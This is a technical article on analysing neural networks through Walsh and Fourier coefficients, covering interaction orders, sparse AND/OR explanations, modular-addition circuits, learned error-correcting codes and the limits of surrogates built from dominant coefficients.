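To check the formula by hand, suppose that there are four patches, the score is the parity x₁x₂x₃, and the pair is patches 1 and 2. The second difference is 4 when patch 3 is visible and −4 when it is hidden, and patch 4 has no effect. The order-zero interaction is therefore −4. The order-one interaction is 0, the average of 4 from the context showing patch 3 alone and −4 from the context showing patch 4 alone. The order-two interaction is 4. The absolute values 4, 0 and 4 form a U, although all the energy is at degree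 three and the joint effect is equally strong in every context. Squaring the second differences before averaging would give 16 at every order.

The next table does the same for ten patches. Each row except the last gives the typical absolute size of the interaction at every order, relative to order zero. The last row gives the learning strength F(m) for n = 10.

| Function | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
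|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree two or less | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of five patches, including the pair | 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Random function | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Learning strength F(m) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A function of degree two or less always gives a flat curve. Strong ends and a weak middle therefore show that a network has some energy above degree two. (The converse fails: the parity of all ten patches also gives a flat curve, because only its sign changes with the order.)

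A function can have most of its energy at the middle degrees and still show the dip. The parity of five patches has all its energy at degree five, the middle degree, yet its interaction is zero at the middle order. The random function, which has an unrelated score for every mask, has 66% of its variance at degrees four to six and still gives a deep U. Its strength at order m is proportional to 1/√C(8, m), the second factor in F(m). Averaging therefore produces the theorem's dip whenever values in different contexts are unrelated, with or without training. The first factor makes the theoretical curve lopsided, so the curve rises only to 0.11 at the complete end.

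### How much energy lies above degree two

At the middle order, most of the higher-degree terms are nearly zero, so the interaction is usually close to four times the pair's Walsh coefficient. Random masks give the same result because they mostly leave medium-sized contexts. Weak interactions at the middle order therefore suggest that the coefficients on pairs are small compared with the joint effects in nearly empty and nearly complete images.

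The value at each end of the curve is a sum of coefficients, not of their squares, so many tiny coefficients of the same sign can dominate it. Suppose a mask function of 256 patches has coefficient c on every pair, 3c/254 on every triple, and zero at higher degrees. Each pair belongs to 254 triples, whose coefficients add up to 3c. The interaction is then −8c with an empty context, 4c at the middle order and 16c with a complete context. The absolute values form a clear U, but degree three has only 1.2% as much energy as degree two. For a random function of ten patches, 95% of the variance is above degree two. The curve's shape alone therefore doesn't show whether a function is nearly quadratic or has almost all its energy at higher degrees.

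Deng and colleagues used training losses that encourage or suppress chosen orders to produce networks whose curves peaked at middle orders instead of forming a U. But such a peak doesn't imply energy at middle degrees either. If the pair's coefficient is c and the degree-four coefficients on sets that contain the pair add up to −c, their contributions cancel at the lowest and highest orders and leave slightly more than 4c at middle orders.

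Changing the curve had little effect on accuracy. In the 2021 paper, four versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored between 86.7% and 88.7% on CIFAR-10. Overfitting changed more. Suppressing high orders cut the gap between AlexNet's training and test losses from 0.58 to 0.38, while suppressing low orders raised it to 0.76. On census data, suppressing high orders and encouraging low ones raised one dense network's accuracy under a standard attack from 38% to 42%, and doing the opposite lowered it to 7%. High orders describe responses to changes in a nearly complete input, so it makes sense that they matter for such attacks. These results do not establish which Walsh degrees the losses changed.

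### Short lists of AND and OR interactions

Ren and Zhang, two of the paper's authors, also argue that networks have very sparse interactions. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), they and a colleague approximate a mask function by

score ≈ constant + Σ a(T) · AND(T) + Σ b(T) · OR(T).

AND(T) is 1 if every part in T is visible, and OR(T) is 1 if at least one part is. Here the order of an interaction is the number of parts in T, not the size of a context.

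For each picture or prompt, they chose ten parts and fitted this formula to the network's scores on all 1,024 masks. The models included four image classifiers, tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, tested on 100 sentences, and a network for 3D shapes, tested with nine parts per shape. Depending on the model, 10 to 79 interactions per input had effects above a small threshold. The 100 largest effects reproduced the scores with an R² of 0.997. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar count, typically no more than about 50 interactions per input.

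The fitting method favours short lists of effects. Ten parts give 2,048 possible effects but only 1,024 scores, so many combinations fit equally well. Zhang, Ren and Lou choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects, and allow each score an error of up to 2% of the average difference between complete and fully masked inputs. The sparsity still reflects something about the networks, because no choice of 100 terms would bring the R² of a random function near 0.997.

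It also reflects the choice of parts. In the image classifiers, the ten parts were the most active of 25 blocks in an early layer. The other 15 blocks always stayed visible, so more than half of the picture remained even when all ten parts were masked. SPEX, by contrast, removed about half of the words in a text. A hundred terms for ten parts are also a poor guide to how many a complete picture would need, because the number of possible terms doubles with each additional part.

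Some of the interactions recur across inputs, which suggests that they are not just artefacts of fitting. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, a list of 100 common interactions among nine parts of the face included 83% of the large interactions in a typical picture. The corresponding figure for 3D shapes of motorbikes was 69%.

Zhang, Ren and Lou also try to prove that sparsity follows when a network's average score rises smoothly as more parts become visible, as it does in well-trained networks. A smooth rise in the average isn't enough to guarantee sparsity. For example, if a score rises in equal steps, we can add a random number to each mask's score, with the numbers for masks of the same size summing to zero. The averages stay the same, but the function now needs nearly as many terms as there are masks.

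A further quantity in their bound, η, rules this out. It is small when positive and negative interactions of the same order cancel. They measure η rather than derive it, and its mean was 0.38 for language models and 0.25 for image classifiers, so cancellation was usually limited. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier proof that uses different conditions, including the assumption that a network has no interactions of extremely high order.

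### Converting conjunctions into parities

A function's coefficients in the basis of ANDs, or conjunctions, are its Möbius coefficients. Let μ(T) be the coefficient on AND(T) when the formula uses no ORs. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, give exact formulas for converting between Möbius and Walsh coefficients. With visible parts coded as +1, they become

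f̂(S) = Σ μ(T) / 2^|T|, over the sets T that contain S,

μ(S) = 2^|S| · Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · f̂(T), over the sets T that contain S.

The first formula expresses a conjunction of d parts as a sum of 2^d parities with coefficients of equal size. The second expresses a parity of d parts as a sum of 2^d conjunctions, with coefficients that grow to 2^d in size. The parity of ten parts therefore has one nonzero Walsh coefficient and 1,024 nonzero Möbius coefficients, and the conjunction of ten parts has the reverse. For this reason, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, search for conjunctions directly when they expect a function to consist mainly of them. Their method assumes that all but a limited number of the Möbius coefficients are exactly zero.

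A short list of conjunctions can stay short when converted to parities. A conjunction of two parts contributes to only three parities besides the constant, so any list of singles and pairs from ten parts converts to at most 55. A conjunction of all ten parts needs a long list, but it has little variance under random masks because they rarely leave every part visible. With an effect of 1, its variance is 0.001, compared with 0.19 for a conjunction of two parts. A conjunction of many parts can therefore be important for the complete input and still contribute little to the R² over all masks.

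The size of a Möbius coefficient also does not give its term's share of the energy. Grabisch and Labreuche, as well as Erginbas and colleagues, point out that conjunctions are not orthogonal. Under random masks, a conjunction of two parts has a correlation of 0.65 with the conjunction that adds a third part. The squared coefficients therefore do not add up to the variance, and removing one term changes the best coefficients for the others.

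Because of these differences, the counts of 10 to 79 interactions cannot be read as counts of large Walsh coefficients. The exact Walsh spectrum of each input could be computed from the 1,024 scores without running the network again, but Zhang, Ren and Lou report only AND and OR effects. Including ORs makes the comparison even harder, because writing an OR of d parts with ANDs alone takes 2^d − 1 conjunctions.

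The Möbius basis also shows why the U-shaped curve and the claim of sparse interactions are compatible. The second difference in a context S is the sum of μ(T) over the sets T that contain the pair and whose other members are all visible in S. Averaging over contexts of size m gives

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = Σ μ(T) · C(m, u) / C(n−2, u), where u = |T| − 2.

At order zero, the interaction equals the pair's own Möbius coefficient. At the highest order, it is the sum of the coefficients of all conjunctions that contain the pair. For the parity x₁x₂x₃, the coefficients are −4 on the pair and 8 on all three patches, so with four patches the interactions at orders 0, 1 and 2 are again −4, 0 and 4. A strong interaction in a nearly complete picture can therefore come from small conjunctions, and a network's interaction strength can form a pronounced U across orders without any conjunction of hundreds of patches.

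### High-order interactions during overfitting

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked AND and OR interactions during the training of three convolutional networks on small photographs, CIFAR-10 and pictures of birds. While the training and test losses stayed close together, the networks mostly had low-order interactions. Once the losses began to diverge, higher-order interactions appeared, with positive and negative effects that largely offset each other. These higher-order interactions appeared only for some pictures, which the paper calls confusing samples. Two networks with similar accuracy usually had different confusing samples, but giving them the same first layer made the sets similar.

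Zhang, Ren and Lou found a similar sequence in VGG-16 over 256 epochs. Middle- and high-order interactions weakened at first, then grew again as the network overfitted. The researchers also trained a second network on separate images. The two networks shared more than 70% of first-order interactions and about 33% of sixth-order interactions.

This gradual change is compatible with the finding that the U-shaped curve is stable from the tenth pass onwards, because the two findings use different definitions of order. In the first, order is the number of parts in an interaction, while in the second it is the number of parts around a pair.

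Overfitting may still move little Walsh energy to high degrees, because Möbius coefficients amplify small irregularities. The coefficient on k parts is a sum of 2^k scores with alternating signs. If the scores have independent errors of typical size e, the coefficient's error is about 2^(k/2) · e, or 32e for ten parts. A Walsh coefficient averages all 1,024 scores, which reduces the error to e/32. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) warns that slight noise in the output can strongly affect the high-order interactions. To reduce this problem, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues let their fitting procedure adjust each score by up to 2% of the difference between the complete and the fully masked input.

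The amplification also produces offsetting signs. Suppose the score for one mask, with three of ten parts visible, changes by δ. The Möbius coefficients change on all 128 sets that contain those three parts, half by +δ and half by −δ. In the Walsh basis, every coefficient changes by only ±δ/1024. A mask function that becomes slightly more irregular on certain pictures would therefore gain many offsetting high-order interactions. This fits the observations on confusing samples, but the strength of these interactions does not show how much of the variance is involved.

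## When a few dominant coefficients describe a network and when they do not

On some tasks, researchers have removed all but a network's few largest coefficients and found that it still worked. These cases are the best evidence for explaining a network by its dominant coefficients alone. The clearest example is a small network that learned to add.

### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that sums start again from zero at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but there are so few pairs that they could run the network on all of them and compute its spectrum exactly.

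The network represents each number a by the sines and cosines of w·a for several values of w, each a multiple of 2π/113. It combines the two numbers through the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets a raw score of roughly

score(c) = Σ α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every cosine in this sum peaks when c is the correct answer. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

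A single frequency could in principle identify the correct answer, but the best wrong answer would score only 0.15% less. A wrong answer that scores nearly as high at one frequency usually scores much lower at another, so adding frequencies widens the gap. With equal weights on the five frequencies that the network used, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

The formula explains 95% of the variance in the raw scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by ablation, removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. The five frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient for this network's performance, which the variance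 explained would not establish alone.

The result holds for the raw scores but not for the probabilities that softmax makes from them. The trained network gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1, so the probability of a particular answer c is almost 1 on the 113 pairs that add up to c and almost 0 on all the others. That function has nearly equal energy at all 56 frequencies, so it takes 51 of them to account for 90% of its variance.

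The spectrum became concentrated only late in training. In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised its training pairs without using the key frequencies. It then gradually built the circuit that uses them. Its weights became much sparser in the Fourier basis between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Networks trained without any regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, never generalised.

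The number of frequencies also depends on the network and how it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, while one-layer networks without attention used every frequency available. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules on addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their test accuracy, and those trained with a rule called DFC needed 9.3. Even the lower figure is nearly half of the possible frequencies, a much weaker concentration than five out of 56.

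### Learned error-correcting codes

*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues, 2023) examines TurboAE, a set of convolutional networks that learn an error-correcting code. The code turns a 100-bit message into three coded streams. In the binary version, each output bit depends on five neighbouring message bits, so 32 Walsh coefficients completely describe each stream's rule.

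| Stream | Largest coefficients | Share of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parity of five bits, −0.81 | 66% |
| 2 | The parity of four bits, 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | Four parities of three to five bits, each about ±0.5 | 25% each |

The second stream is the ideal case because one coefficient describes the whole rule. The third stream has no single dominant term. Any one of its four parities, with the right sign, matches the output on only 75% of messages, and describing the whole rule requires all four.

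Devroye and colleagues also retrained the networks several times. A few coefficients nearly always dominated, and in the examples they show, at most five of the 32 held 95% of the energy. Single-bit parities dominated before training, but parities of more bits replaced them during training. These networks therefore ended up sparse but not low-degree, the opposite of the dense networks that Gorji and colleagues trained on artificial functions.

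Devroye and colleagues found the large coefficients with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which does not require knowing in advance which of the 100 bits matter. It divides the possible sets of bits into groups, estimates each group's total energy from random inputs, discards the groups below a threshold and divides the rest again. Each estimate took 25 runs of the network for the pure parity, which has only one coefficient to find, compared with 200 for the first stream and 800 for the third.

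### Arithmetic and calendars in language models

Similar structure appears in large models trained on general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with six to eight billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They ran one, GPT-J, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and took the Fourier transform of its internal activations as a function of the number. The spectrum had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10.

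They then modelled the activations with nine functions of the number a: a itself, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. They call this fit a helix because a straight line and a circle make a helix when plotted together.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum, replacing its activations for the first number with the helix fit for a different number, and measuring how much the score of the answer matching the new number rose. Inserting the real activations for the new number raised the score by 8.3, and the helix fit raised it by 7.2, or 86% as much. A nine-term polynomial fit raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable functions does not by itself explain the result.

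The same fit worked less well on some other tasks. It recovered 95% of the effect for subtracting 23, but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5 and 68% for solving x − a = 0. On those last two tasks and on integer division, a principal-component fit of the same size did better than the helix. The activations therefore probably contain other structure that these tasks use. The fit was also less complete for individual neurons. Replacing the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with periodic formulas gave about 75% of the performance achieved with their real inputs.

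Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, examined questions about months, weekdays, hours and musical notes. In one prompt, a conference is scheduled between January and March, and the model must name the month that is as long after May as March is after January. If the months in the prompt are A, B and C, in that order, the answer is C + B − A, modulo 12. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct month among its top three choices 85% of the time.

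They ran the model on the possible combinations of months and split its activations into a mean and parts for each month alone, each pair, and all three together, as in a Walsh expansion but with twelve values per input instead of two. A Fourier transform then showed how each part depends on the months. If the part for A and B depends only on the difference B − A, all its energy lies at the 11 of 121 frequency pairs in which one frequency is the negative of the other. A random part would have 9% of its energy there.

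All three pair parts had far more than 9% of their energy at these frequencies. But removing the part for B and C, or the part for C and A, hardly changed the model's accuracy. Removing the part for A and B around layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy, as did removing the three-way part from about layer 18 on. Control prompts suggested that the pattern in the pair parts can arise only because the months occur together in a prompt. A concentrated spectrum inside a model can therefore describe structure that the model does not use to answer.

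### What these tasks have in common

In all these tasks, the experimenter knows the right basis before looking at the network. If the answer depends only on the sum of a and b, a two-dimensional Fourier coefficient can be nonzero only when its frequency in a equals its frequency in b. For addition modulo 113, this rule alone means that only 113 of the 12,769 coefficients can be nonzero.

Images have symmetries too, but these spread energy instead of concentrating it. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left does not change the label. If rearranging a function's inputs in a particular way never changes its output, its coefficient on any set of pixels equals its coefficient on the rearranged set. For a classifier of 28 × 28 images that ignored all shifts, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, each coefficient would generally be repeated on 784 sets of pixels. Majority is an extreme case because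 its output stays the same under every rearrangement of its inputs, so all its coefficients of the same degree are equal.

The inputs are also unusually easy to analyze. Messages are random bits and all pairs of numbers are equally likely, so the waves or parities are orthonormal on the inputs the network receives. The experimenter can often test every possible input, and then doesn't have to guess how the network behaves on the rest. In photographs and sentences, however, the parts depend on one another, and there are too many possible inputs to list.

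Finally, a rule with a short formula determines the answer exactly, but no such formula is known for whether a photograph shows a frog. Spectra measured on real data are correspondingly less concentrated. The labels of CIFAR-10 have long power-law tails in kernel bases, and the coefficients that SPEX found on longer texts left roughly a quarter to a half of the variance unexplained.

### What the dropped coefficients can hide

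If a surrogate keeps only a network's dominant coefficients, its mean squared error equals the energy in the terms it drops. When the network's outputs are +1 and −1, that energy also limits how often the surrogate's sign is wrong. Both the mean squared error and the rate of wrong signs are averages over the input distribution, so they do not limit the error on any particular input.

Suppose a model's score jumps by E when a text contains all of 20 particular words. Random masks that keep each word with probability one half keep all 20 about once in a million times, so the jump contributes a variance of only about E²/1,000,000. If the score otherwise has a variance of 1, a surrogate with an R² of 0.99 can leave out a variance of 0.01, and can therefore miss a jump of 100 standard deviations.

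Testing more random masks would be unlikely to reveal the jump, because a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one with all 20 words. Searching for large Walsh coefficients would not find it either, because its energy is spread equally over about a million of them, each very small. Yet the surrogate would be badly wrong on the complete text, which always contains all 20 words and is the input people most want to explain. A jump that needs only three words is much easier to find, because its variance is 0.11 · E².

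Keeping the largest coefficients gives the best approximation for a given number of terms only if error is measured by mean squared error. Episkoposian compares this choice with the best possible approximation of the same length under other measures of error. When errors are raised to the fourth power before averaging, which gives large errors more weight, keeping the N largest Walsh coefficients can be worse than the best choice by a factor that grows like N^(1/4), or around ten for 10,000 terms. Someone who cares about a network's worst mistakes may therefore need different terms, or different weights on the same terms.

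The majority function poses a different problem because its single-input coefficients are all small and equal. With 101 inputs, each is about 0.08 and holds 0.6% of the energy. Predicting the outcome from one input succeeds 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Leaving one input out of the vote produces a tie in 8% of cases and otherwise doesn't affect the outcome. Ablating one coefficient at a time, as in the test on the modular-addition network, would make each look unimportant, although together they determine the output. Keeping only the ten largest would also mean choosing ten of the 101 arbitrarily.

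### What low sensitivity guarantees

Low average sensitivity, which Hahn and colleagues found in simple text classification, does not guarantee that a few coefficients describe a network. If the average sensitivity is 3, at most 10% of the energy lies above degree 30. But a function of 100 inputs has about 5 × 10²⁵ parities of degree 30 or less, so this bound does not usefully limit the length of an explanation.

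Friedgut's junta theorem goes further. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) states the theorem for outputs with two values and independent inputs that are not too heavily biased: if the average sensitivity stays bounded, a junta approximates the function, and the number of inputs in the junta does not depend on how many the function has. In O'Donnell's textbook, the number of inputs needed for a sensitivity s and an error rate ε is at most

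2^(C · s/ε), for some constant C.

With s = 3, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the bound is about a billion inputs. This is informative for functions with arbitrarily many inputs, but not for a text of 100 words. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, 2019) notes more generally that the theorem becomes useless once the average sensitivity grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs.

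A better guarantee might come from the Fourier entropy-influence conjecture, which Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai proposed in 1996. It states that every function f with outputs +1 and −1 satisfies

spectral entropy of f ≤ C · average sensitivity of f,

with the same constant C for all functions. A limit on entropy also limits the number of large coefficients. If the entropy is H, the coefficients with energy below 2^(−H/ε) hold at most a share ε of the total. The others number at most 2^(H/ε), because their energies can't add up to more than 1.

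The Fourier Entropy–Influence conjecture is still open as of November 2026, according to *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026). *The Fourier Entropy–Influence Conjecture for certain classes of Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, Wright and Zhou) proved it for symmetric functions, which include majority. Majority of 101 bits has an entropy of about 22 and an average sensitivity of 8.0, so its ratio is below 3. Other researchers have proved the conjecture for random functions and several kinds of decision tree. A recent preprint by Shmalo covers every linear threshold function, and so any single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, but it does not cover networks with many units.

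A proof of the conjecture would not guarantee short explanations in practice. Paraashar and Saurabh note that the constant must be above 6.45. For an average sensitivity of 3, the conjecture would then allow an entropy of 19 bits. The bound on the number of coefficients needed to capture 90% of the energy would be about 2¹⁹³, which is more than the 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients that a function of 100 inputs has. A particular function can need far fewer, but an analyst would have to measure its spectrum to find out.

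The entropy in the conjecture also includes the constant term, so a detector of something rare can have low spectral entropy just because its output hardly varies. For the conjunction of ten bits, with outputs +1 and −1, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A surrogate that always predicts "absent" would capture 99.6% of the energy but explain none of the variance.

Paraashar and Saurabh prove a different kind of limit, which applies to functions that a randomised procedure can compute with at most a one-third chance of error by querying parities of the input. The spectral entropy of such a function is at most a constant times the number of queries. A function that needs only a few queries therefore has a fairly concentrated spectrum, even if the parities have high degree, as with the parity of all the bits, which takes one query.

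A theorem from late 2026 guarantees that low-degree functions have at least one input with a minimum influence, where influence measures how much flipping an input changes the output. It applies to functions of two-valued inputs whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a class. If such a function has no terms above degree d and its variance is not tiny, at least one input has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, however many inputs there are. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof, which the company Physical Superintelligence obtained with an internal Claude model.

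The bound is about 1/64 at degree two and about one in 730 million at degree 30, so it is informative only for very low degrees. It also requires the terms above degree d to be absent, while measured spectra usually have a tail. Even when the bound guarantees an influential input, no coefficient has to be large, because the input's influence can be spread over many sets. The bound does support another form of explanation, in which one fixes the value of an influential input, finds an influential input of the function that remains, and continues until the output is nearly constant. For most settings of the inputs, the number of steps grows only as a power of the degree, even when no short list of coefficients describes the function. The inputs that matter later can depend on the values found earlier, which a fixed list of dominant coefficients cannot express.

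### Interchangeable coefficients

The guarantees above assume independent inputs. When inputs depend on one another, several large coefficients can describe the same behaviour. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) illustrates this with five binary inputs that occur in only four combinations.

| | Combination 1 | Combination 2 | Combination 3 | Combination 4 |
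|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x₁ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input x₂ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Input x₃ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Input x₄ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Input x₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The output always equals x₃, x₄, and the product x₁x₂, all three of which are the same. Since x₅ never changes, multiplying by it makes no difference. Reing and colleagues set the output to zero on the 28 combinations that never occur and compute the Walsh coefficients as usual. Eight of the 32 coefficients then equal 1/8, and the others are zero. The nonzero coefficients belong to the sets {3}, {4}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, and each of these with input 5 added.

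An analyst who looked only at the largest coefficients could report that the output depends on one input, on an interaction between two, or on an interaction among all five. Each answer fits the data perfectly, but they predict different outputs when only x₃ changes. We can't tell from the data which prediction is right, because x₃ never changes alone. Real data has many such regularities. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, and each one doubles the number of interchangeable sets, as x₅ does here.

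Reing and colleagues propose Activation Spectroscopy, a method that searches for coefficients that are both large and free of this redundancy. It treats each neuron in a layer as on or off and represents the output as a function of these patterns. The search follows the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, except that it does not add a neuron to a set if the neuron nearly matches some combination of the neurons already there. In the five-input example, this prevents {1, 2, 3, 4} from being counted as a four-way interaction.

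On a test function of four inputs, the method recovered the true importance of each input exactly, while eight other attribution methods did not. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers defined importance as influence, calculated from the Walsh coefficients. Treating neurons as on or off could also discard information, although in their experiments each on-off pattern corresponded to a single set of activations.

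The check selects the simplest description, which is a sensible convention for a reader but doesn't establish which description matches the network's computation. In the example, {3} and {4} are equally simple, and only changing one of them inside the network can show which one it uses. Arora and colleagues made such changes for pairs of months and found that two of the three pair parts did not matter.

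### What a partial reading is good for

A surrogate can predict decisions well even if its R² is modest. The 101 single-input terms of the majority function explain only 64% of the variance, but the sign of their sum is always correct. In Reing and colleagues' four-input function, the largest coefficient is 5/8 and accounts for 39% of the energy, and the sign of that term alone matches the output on 13 of the 16 input settings. Predicting a network's decision can therefore take fewer terms than predicting its score.

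A partial list can also rank inputs by importance. An input's influence is the total spectral energy, as a share of the variance, on the sets that contain it. If the listed sets containing an input have energy K, and the whole list misses a share M of the variance, the input's true influence is between K and K + M. The ranking of two inputs is therefore certain if their values of K differ by more than M. Such rankings are reliable on the shortest film reviews, where SPEX explained nearly all the variance. On the longest reviews, M is 0.29, and few words out of a thousand could differ by that much. The ranking may still be right, but the R² is too low to guarantee it.

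The same list of coefficients also predicts how the output will change when someone flips an input. The mean squared error of this prediction is four times the missing energy on the sets that contain that input, which is often much less than the total missing energy. This error is again an average over randomly masked texts, so edits to the complete text need to be tested separately. SPEX has passed some of these tests. In one, deleting a sentence identified from its coefficients made a model answer a trolley problem correctly more often.

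The interventions on internal activations give stronger support. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate when Arora and colleagues kept only the mean and the three-way part of the activations in its later layers. The modular-addition network also improved when it kept only its key frequencies. In both cases a few components were enough to do the task.

But a surrogate that does the task better than the network is not a complete description of the network. The unmodified Llama model makes mistakes that the restricted one avoids, so the removed parts must contribute to those mistakes. An analyst can ignore those parts when explaining how the model gets calendar questions right, but has to study them to explain why it gets some wrong.

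### What a report of dominant coefficients should state

Whether a list of dominant coefficients supports a conclusion depends on details that are easy to leave out. An analyst who publishes such a list should state:

- Which function the spectrum belongs to. It could be a raw score, a probability, an internal activation or a mask function for one particular text. For addition modulo 113, the choice between scores and probabilities changes the answer from five frequencies to 51.
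- The input distribution and the basis, including what replaces a removed word or patch.
- How many terms the list has, and what share of the variance they reproduce on fresh inputs. The constant term should not count towards this share, because it makes an almost constant function look well explained.
- The smallest coefficient and the highest degree that the search could have found. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the missing energy is absent from a part of the spectrum or merely invisible to the method.
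- Which other sets of inputs would fit the data equally well.
- What happens to the network when only the listed terms remain, and when they alone are missing. Both results need a comparison with randomly chosen terms, such as the one in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which averages 20 random choices for each network.
- The largest errors as well as the average one, and the error on complete, unmodified inputs. Random sampling will almost never produce a trigger of 20 words, so anyone who suspects one has to construct the inputs that would set it off.
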